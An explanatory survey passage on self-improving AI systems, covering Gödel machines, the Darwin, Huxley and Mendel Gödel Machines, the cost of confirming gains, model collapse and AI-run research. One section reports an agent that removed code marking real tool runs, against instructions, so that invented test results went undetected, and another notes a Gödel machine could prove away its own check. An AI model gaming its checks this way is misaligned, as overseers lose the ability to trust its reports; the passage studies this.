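To obtain the guarantee, Zhang and colleagues make the evaluation a proof check and the modification a proof search, and supply axioms and a utility function. They show that the program adopts the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, in the same order, and behaves the same way in between. Schmidhuber's theorem therefore applies, since the program has in effect become a Gödel machine. It also has the same weakness, because the guarantee requires the axioms to be true and Zhang and colleagues assume only that they are consistent.

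The result doesn't apply to today's language models. Zhang and colleagues find no good evidence that these models have complete access to their own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text a model can read at once. Qwen3.5-27B edited its own weights, but it relied on test scores rather than proofs.

They also prove that an introspective program can, in principle, rewrite every part of its code. A safety rule in the code is therefore permanent only if something outside the program enforces it. The same is true of a Gödel machine's requirement for proof, since the machine can replace its checking routine once it has proved that doing so raises expected utility. If an axiom is false, the machine could use a valid proof to remove the only check on its later rewrites. Practical systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaced the proof with tests.

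## Self-rewriting programs that test changes instead of proving them

A system that can't prove a change beneficial can still make the change, measure what happens, and undo it if the results are poor. This lets it try changes that a Gödel machine would reject for lack of proof. But a useless change can pass a test by luck, and making that unlikely takes a lot of testing.

### Undoing changes that did not pay off

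Schmidhuber worked on this approach before he proposed the Gödel machine. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that collects rewards over a single long lifetime and sometimes changes its own behaviour.

1. Before each change, the learner saves what it is about to overwrite on a stack, a list from which it removes the newest item first. Tags on the stack record the time and the total reward so far.
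2. At a checkpoint, the success-story algorithm calculates the average reward per step since the newest tag and since the tag before it (or since the start of the learner's life).
3. If reward has come faster since the newest tag, the changes stay. Otherwise the algorithm undoes all changes made since that tag and repeats the comparison for the next one down.

After each checkpoint, the surviving changes therefore satisfy

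R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

where R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times on the remaining tags.

Suppose a learner makes change A at step 100, when its total reward is 10, and change B at step 200, when the total is 30. At step 300 the total is 45. The learner has earned 0.15 per step since B and 0.175 per step since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A, because 0.175 is above the lifetime average of 0.15.

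The rate since A includes everything the learner earned after B. A change that mainly helps the learner make better changes later can therefore survive, much as the Gödel machine's utility counts the benefits of later rewrites. But the Gödel machine evaluates a change by its expected future benefits, while the success-story algorithm uses past results and assumes that whatever has helped so far will continue to help. It also has only one history to use as evidence, so it can't distinguish a good change from a lucky period.

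In one experiment, the learner had to compute functions that became harder over time, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. One of its instructions changed the probabilities of its own instructions. It learned the hardest function after about 100 million attempts, whereas random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. Only about 200 of its roughly 500,000 self-modifications were still in place at the end. The learner modified itself much more often early on and less often once there was little left to learn, but Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is difficult to determine how well it had learned to modify itself.

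### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The success-story algorithm makes a single sequence of changes and can only backtrack along it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) instead keeps a growing archive of programs, any of which can be the starting point for the next change. The programs are coding agents, which give a language model instructions and tools for working on software. The agents rewrite their own code but don't change the language model.

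The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round goes as follows.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads a record of one of the parent's failures and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt another 140.
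5. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

(These numbers are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects.) An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so it still has about half the chance of the better agent with four children. Scores therefore affect how often an agent reproduces, but a low score never removes it.

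The table shows the best agents after 80 rounds. The Polyglot column shows results on 50 of the 225 exercises in Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always changes the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
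| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The archive mattered because, without it, the system always built on its newest agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system, by contrast, reached its best SWE-bench agent through some ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

The last row is the most informative about self-improvement. Letting modified agents make the next changes added 11 points on SWE-bench and raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%. Ling and colleagues found no clear benefit in a similar comparison with edited weights, so these gains are better evidence that a system became better at changing itself. But the SWE-bench result comes from a single run, and the first agent edited files clumsily. One early improvement let agents replace a short passage without rewriting the whole file, which would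 make any later change easier but doesn't show that agents would keep getting better at editing.

The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while versions without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. The rules for choosing parents and the instructions for proposing improvements stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) extended the system so that agents could also rewrite the procedure for proposing changes, because an agent can get better at coding without getting better at deciding what to change.

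### An agent that disabled its own test

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system work on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agents. With very long inputs, Claude sometimes wrote a command and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the agents' code added markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in Claude's own text, the scoring program counted the tool use as fake.

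One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Another got a perfect score after only two rounds of changes by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Claude could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents because this kind of gaming was more frequent when agents could read it.

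Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. Removing the markers raises the score, so a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have proved the change worthwhile.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents with higher scores will also have better descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that this is only weakly true. They instead judged each agent by its own results combined with those of all its descendants.

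Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks, and its two children solve 3 of 10 each. The family's success rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Agent B solves only 4 of 10, but its children solve 6 and 7, so its family's rate is 57%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if both had the same number of children, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random number for each family based on its success rate and picks the family with the highest draw. The draws vary more for families with fewer results, which gives those families a chance of being picked. After every task, it also decides whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one, so it spends less time on poor agents.

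On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new measure correlated at 0.78 with the best later score among an agent's descendants, compared with 0.28 for the Darwin measure. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, they are 0.51 and 0.41, a much smaller difference. On Polyglot, the new measure was clearly better with or without the weighting.

After 800 task attempts, the best Huxley agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks and the best Darwin agent solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley search used less than half as much processor time. A longer Huxley search on all 500 tasks raised accuracy from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks that the search had not used, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, up from 34.8% for the starting agent. This was about the same as the 39.6% scored by SWE-agent, which people designed, with the same language model.

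Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of how well each agent's descendants will do would be enough to build a Gödel machine for this setting. The proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources and that tests are repeatable. It supports few conclusions about the Huxley-Gödel Machine itself, which has to use a few results to estimate how well descendants will do.

### Comparing failures

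In both systems, an agent bases each change on one failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch. The archive already holds these records, so the comparisons need no extra tests. All the agents in the table use Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion weights.

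| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents from the Polyglot search | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, agents from the Polyglot search | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel agent also scored 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, so its gain was not limited to the 60 that guided the search. The Huxley agent's large gain on Polyglot hardly carried over to the other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues ran few repeats, so the exact size of Mendel's lead is uncertain.

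The language model did not change, so it must already have been able to solve most of the Polyglot tasks. The starting program was holding it back, much as looping held back the small Qwen model that Astra edited. The same seems true of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, solved 19.0% of tasks with the starting agent and 59.5% with the evolved one.

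### Why code is easier to change than weights

All of these systems edit code and leave the language model's weights unchanged. Code is easier to edit in several ways. Language models learn from a huge amount of it and can usually tell what a line is for. An agent can add a tool for replacing text without knowing how the language model will decide to use it. A broken program also tends to fail at once, so testing it on ten tasks is enough to reject it, whereas a damaged network may still write fluent text. A better program can often run with a different language model, while an edit to one model's weights is usually useless in another.

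The fixed language model also limits these systems. Better tools help it use the abilities it already has, but they don't improve its judgement about what to change next. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents rewrite the code that trains the language model, and Wang and colleagues suggest extending their search to weights. Either approach would need reliable tests for changes that take much more computation.

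### What it costs to detect a gain

Suppose two versions of a model each answer their own random sample of problems. The number of answers each version needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the accuracy and d is the gain. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (the test's power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

At 57% accuracy, 2p(1 − p) is 0.49, so detecting a gain of one point takes 7.85 × 0.49/0.01², or about 38,000 answers per version. Detecting a gain of 6.6 points, the size of Qwen3.5-27B's best edit of itself, takes about 880. The required number of answers grows with the inverse square of the gain, so a system whose gains halve each round needs four times as many answers to confirm each new one.

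For coding agents, confirming small gains soon becomes unaffordable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, running 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that rate, confirming a one-point gain would cost about $440,000, twenty times as much as the whole run. SWE-bench Verified also has only 500 tasks, and repeated attempts at the same tasks can't replace new tasks.

Testing both versions on the same problems requires fewer answers, as in Qwen3.5-27B's paired tests of its own edits. Problems that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, and only disagreements add noise. The 0.49 in the formula is the share of problems on which two unrelated versions would disagree, and pairing replaces it with the actual share. If an edit is small enough that the two versions disagree on only 14% of problems, detecting a one-point gain would take about 11,000 independent pairs instead of 38,000 answers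 per version. Several answers to one problem are not independent, so Fan and colleagues averaged them before calculating the margin of error. Pairing helps most with small edits, because larger ones change more answers.

### Choosing the luckiest agent

When a system uses a test to pick the best of many candidates, the winner's score tends to overstate its ability, even if the test is fair. Suppose 80 agents each have a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. Their average score will be about 50%, but the highest score will typically be about 65%. The agent with that score is no better than the others and would probably score about 50% on a second test.

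Repeated selection can also favour agents that really are better at the chosen tasks but not at others. Retesting the winner on the same tasks would reveal a lucky score but not this specialisation, so the final test needs new tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but 30.7% on all 225. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was almost a third smaller on the full set, even though that set included the 50 selection tasks.

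In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) kept the tasks for choosing an agent separate from those for the final test. They ran a version of the Huxley search 12 times in each setting, with 9,280 task evaluations per run. On Polyglot, the average score on the final tasks rose from 57.4% to 64.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 22.0% to 25.7% with GPT-4o. Selection bias therefore doesn't explain all the progress of such systems.

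Darzi and colleagues also tried predicting from an edit's text whether it was worth testing. With GPT-4o on a set of short Python problems, this scored 1.9 points higher than the Huxley search. The margin of error ran from 0.9 points worse to 4.7 points better, so even 12 runs per method were too few to tell which was better.

About half of the full search's gain did not require a long series of self-modifications. Choosing the best of 96 edits, each at most two steps from the starting program, gave 60.6% and 24.2% on the same Polyglot tasks.

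## Why the gains did not keep compounding

In most of these experiments the system improved, but either the gains faded after a few rounds or the researchers stopped too early to see a trend. How far a system can improve this way depends mainly on the size of each gain compared with the one before it.

### A model of shrinking gains

Suppose each round of self-improvement gains r times as much as the round before. If the first gain is g and r stays below 1, the total can never pass

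g / (1 − r)

Qwen3.5-27B's best edit of its own weights gained 6.6 points. With that as the first gain, the model gives:

| r | Second gain | Fifth gain | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 13.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 66 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | None |

Only an r of at least 1 avoids a ceiling. (Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the lower two rows need a scale without a top.)

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* breaks a similar ratio into three parts:

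R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a more capable system speeds up later research, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, R is 0.75, and the effect of any extra improvement fades. Raising χ to 0.8 brings R to 1.2, and the effect grows. In the simplest version of the model, more computing power speeds up progress without changing R, so the speed of progress is not evidence of whether R is above or below 1.

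R can also change as self-improvement proceeds. One version sets σ = 2/(1 − x), where x is 0 today and 1 at the limit of current methods. If χa stays at 3, R starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 when x reaches one third. Self-improvement would compound at first but stop compounding long before the limit.

### Did any experiment measure r?

Fan and colleagues' gains could not compound because every session started from the original weights. Zhang and Li ran five rounds in a row, and dividing each gain by the one before gives 0.42, 0.2, 7 and 0. These ratios mean very little, since every gain was smaller than the margin of error. When models graded their own answers, one set of runs gave a ratio of 0.9, and another gave 1.3 followed by 0.13, so a single ratio above 1 is not enough to show that gains will keep compounding.

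Even precise measurements would not show whether a gain shrank because the editor had not improved or because the remaining faults were harder to fix. To tell these apart, an experiment has to run the old and new editors on the same weights. Ling and colleagues made a similar comparison in a small model and found no clear benefit from editing the editor. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when modified agents made the next changes, and the self-trained optimizers sped up for a while, but neither experiment shows that r stayed at 1 or more.

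Nobody has measured r reliably. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly, which suggests that r is usually below 1 but doesn't explain why.

### People set the outer loop

In every method, people chose the objective, the tasks and most of the architecture. A system that can't change these will eventually reach the best performance they allow and stop improving. Chen and colleagues also review a theoretical result that a system stays within the same class of computation if it only revises itself and does so a finite number of times. This seems to rule out little in practice, because an ordinary computer program could still be far more capable than any that exists today.

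However, a fixed outer loop doesn't have to stop progress early. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, became better than any human player with a fixed goal, rules and learning algorithm. Letting a model change part of the outer loop has not reliably helped. When Cheong and colleagues let a model write its own instructions for producing training data, it did worse than it did with the best human-written instructions.

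The broadest attempt so far is doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026). An agent monitors a network during training and can change its data, objective, update rule and architecture. It also writes small programs and inserts them into the network as extra layers. In one experiment, a transformer had learned classical algorithms for certain input sizes but failed at the sizes in between. The inserted programs raised accuracy at those intermediate sizes from 33% to 79%.

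In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent that redesigned itself, and raised its accuracy on two mathematics competitions from 64% to 71%. People still set the goal and the rules. The gain is about as large as the one from Qwen3.5-27B's best edit, although the models and tests differ too much for a close comparison. We also can't tell from this result whether the redesigned model would be a better designer.

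The fixed outer loop probably limits the total improvement, but it doesn't explain well why the gains fade within two or three rounds.

### What computation can and cannot add

Another explanation is that a system can't learn anything new about the world by rewriting itself. The mathematical basis for this is the data-processing inequality:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

M is some fact about the world, D is everything the system has to work with, and Y is anything it computes from D. I(M; Y) is how many bits of information Y gives about M.

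A model can't edit a stranger's phone number into its weights if the number can't be worked out from those weights or the model's inputs. Similarly, if a prize is in one of eight boxes numbered 1 to 8, and the only clue is that the box's number is even, more thinking can't raise the chance of a correct guess above one in four.

The self-editing experiments got some outside information from the programs that graded the answers, but selection passes on very little of it. In each round, Zhang and Li used a hidden test to choose one of eight changes or reject them all. A choice among nine options conveys at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of information.

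Chen and colleagues cite an argument that language models can't improve without limit by training on their own output, unless they receive a continuing outside signal or learn to build explicit symbolic models. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also points out that the inequality has a limit, because extra computation can make more of the existing information usable even though it can't create information about the world.

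Noughts and crosses is a simple example. The rules already determine that perfect play ends in a draw, but a child who has just learned them doesn't know this and can't yet play perfectly. By working through the possible games, the child gains a real ability without any new information.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) built a theory around such cases. The standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom knowing the rules of a game is much the same as knowing how to play it perfectly. The paper's measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. One can estimate it roughly by training a network on the data and measuring the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

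They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by running the rules, but one with limited computing power does better by learning to recognise the objects that emerge, such as gliders, which travel across the grid. The limited observer can end up learning more structure than the short program that produced the data seems to contain.

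Similarly, axioms determine which theorems follow, but finding a proof takes computation. A proof checker can then confirm the proof without outside help, and a model can train on it. This is how the model in *Propose, Solve, Verify* kept improving on programming tasks that it set itself.

A model can still run out of things to learn from data it generates itself. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), useful data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the model's size and computing budget. Once the model has learned what it can from one batch, similar batches are too simple, so the process that generates them must improve too.

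The information argument explains why a model can't learn new facts by editing its own weights. But the experiments in which language models edited their own weights used mathematics problems, whose answers follow from rules the models had mostly learned already. Those models were probably far from the limit that the inequality sets.

### Ability that was already there

Most successful edits seem to have brought out an ability the model already had. Hu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence, because GPT-6 Astra edited the same small model for several kinds of test.

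| Test | Before | After the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 21.4% | 58.1% | +36.7 points |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.4% | 37.8% | +29.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 34.2% | 35.1% | +0.9 |
| Medical knowledge (MedXpertQA) | 10.6% | 10.8% | +0.2 |

Astra discarded the last two edits and kept the original weights. The large gains came on tests where the model often failed to finish an answer properly, and hardly any came on tests of knowledge. The 9-billion-weight model already got nearly all the mathematics problems right, and editing didn't help it with mathematics.

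Helping a model finish more of its answers can raise its accuracy only until it finishes all of them. The original Qwen3.5-27B had an overall accuracy of 57%, but got 86% of its finished answers right. If an edit made it finish every answer, and the unfinished problems were no harder than the others, its overall accuracy would rise to 86%. The limit is probably lower, because problems that take longer tend to be harder.

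The best edit gained 6.6 of those 29 points, so there was room for more. Released ability therefore explains why such gains must end, but not why a second or third edit would add nothing.

### Damage from repeated updating

A system that keeps changing itself may also become worse at learning. In 2024, researchers described two ways in which this happens.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks were equally hard on average. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse. They had become less able to learn new tasks, which is different from forgetting old ones.

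The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, even when its surroundings never changed. It improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every attempt. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, assigns new random weights to a tiny share of the least-used units at every step. With it, networks kept their ability to learn for as long as the experiments ran.

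Language models lose plasticity too, but slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens each time. After every full rotation, they measured how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually got slower at it. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before this began was roughly

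T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights outside the table of word vectors. A model ten times as large therefore lasts only about seven times as long. If the formula holds for larger models, one with 7 billion weights would begin to lose plasticity after about 9 trillion tokens.

That is a great deal of training, and the five rounds of small weight edits in Zhang and Li's experiment involved none. Loss of plasticity is therefore very unlikely to have caused the gains to fade there, though it could matter for a model that keeps learning for years.

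The other kind of damage is model collapse, which affects models that train on text written by earlier models. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some rare fact, and each model learns from 1,000 documents written by the model before it. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents mentions the fact. If none does, the next model cannot learn it, and neither can its successors. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found that small language models trained this way lost rare content first and then drifted into errors. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

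Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that people don't usually throw old data away. They trained a series of language models on short stories and added each model's output to the original stories instead of replacing them. The loss on real text stayed the same or fell from round to round. In a simplified mathematical version, replacing the data adds 1 unit of error each round, or 10 after ten rounds. Accumulating the data adds 1 unit, then 1/4, then 1/9, and so on, and the total never reaches 1.65.

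A model can avoid collapse without improving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Improvement requires some way to separate good output from bad.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied the effect of having an outside verifier check synthetic data. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The images degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they came to look about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits.

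They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that the system ends up at the verifier's estimate rather than the true value. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, and the model starts at 12. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 10.5, 9.75 and then 9.375. Its error falls from 2 to 0.5 in the first round, falls by a smaller amount to 0.25 in the second, and rises to 0.625 in the third.

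Newer papers give evidence that selecting training data can help or harm. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on verified synthetic data worked better than training on the full human-written dataset. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites an experiment in which selection sped up collapse because the selected data were biased.

Damage of this kind may explain some of the failures of models that write their own training data. In Cheong and colleagues' runs, for example, the proposed instructions became nearly identical and the rewritten passages got worse every round. Such damage can't explain the results of Fan and colleagues, whose model didn't train on its own text or build on its earlier edits.

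### Ordinary training was often the better use of computation

Gradient descent is hard to beat. Astra took most of a day to repair the small Qwen model, while Syed's gradient training took minutes and produced most of the gain. VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training but did worse than ordinary optimizers on large models.

This explains why researchers ran so few rounds. A laboratory with a fixed budget will usually choose the method that gains more per hour of computation, and methods that write weights rarely do. But it doesn't explain why one round should gain less than the last. Researchers can also use both kinds of method, and Syed's combination of a gradient edit with Astra's edit did better than either alone.

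### Stronger writers and AI-run research

These results could soon be out of date, because the systems that wrote the changes were mostly weak. The models that edited their own weights in these experiments had at most 27 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open models. Among the sizes that Fan and colleagues tested, only the largest succeeded. Language models went from writing poor game-playing networks to writing good ones between July and September 2026. If r grows with the ability of the system that writes the changes, values below 1 today would be weak evidence about later models.

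Scale makes a model a better editor, but it also leaves fewer easy faults to fix. It is still unclear which effect is larger, because no published experiment has had the strongest models edit themselves.

A more serious challenge comes from a different route to self-improvement, in which AI systems do research used to train their successors. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

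This route avoids most of the problems above. AI researchers can change the tasks, the data and the architecture, and run experiments that bring in new information. The successor can learn new abilities through ordinary training, and it can start from fresh weights, so damage doesn't have to build up. Goedecke expected language models to contribute in this way.

The reported figures don't show that the process is self-reinforcing, though. If the 26% refers to working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else went on at the old speed, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time and people have to check it, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%. In either case, we still wouldn't know whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did.

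John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks using models to improve new AI systems has brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps and finds this extremely scary.

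Slow development cycles also limit this route. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R in the time it takes to build a successor. If R is 1.5 and a new model takes six months, the gain grows by at most half every six months, no matter how much computing power the laboratory has. But laboratories also learn from each other. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 on their own and benefit as much from each other's improvements as from their own, their combined R is 1.2, so progress across the field could be self-reinforcing even if no single company's was.

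### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would measure r directly. After each round, the original model and the latest model would each edit a copy of the latest model's weights, with the same budget and without notes from earlier rounds. Testing the edited copies on new problems would show which model edited better and whether its lead grew from round to round. Other tests could separate the possible causes.

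| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outer loop | Run two loops from the same weights, and let only one change its tasks and objective | That loop keeps improving after the other stops |
| No new information | Run the same loop on checkable proofs and on facts the model has never met | Only the loop on proofs keeps improving |
| Released ability | Remove the obstacle first, for example by raising the token limit, and then let the model edit | The edits no longer help |
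| Damage | After many rounds, teach the original and the edited model the same new subject | The edited model learns more slowly |
| Inefficient method | Give self-editing and gradient training the same computation in every round | Training gains more, even if neither levels off |
| Weak writers | Measure r for models of several sizes | r rises with size |

Most of these tests are practical with small models. AI-run research is harder to study because each round requires training a new model, and many other things change at the same time. A laboratory could give AI help to a random selection of research projects and compare how quickly they progress with how quickly the others do. It could repeat this with each new model and track how much work a standard improvement takes, to estimate how much AI speeds up research and how quickly research gets harder.
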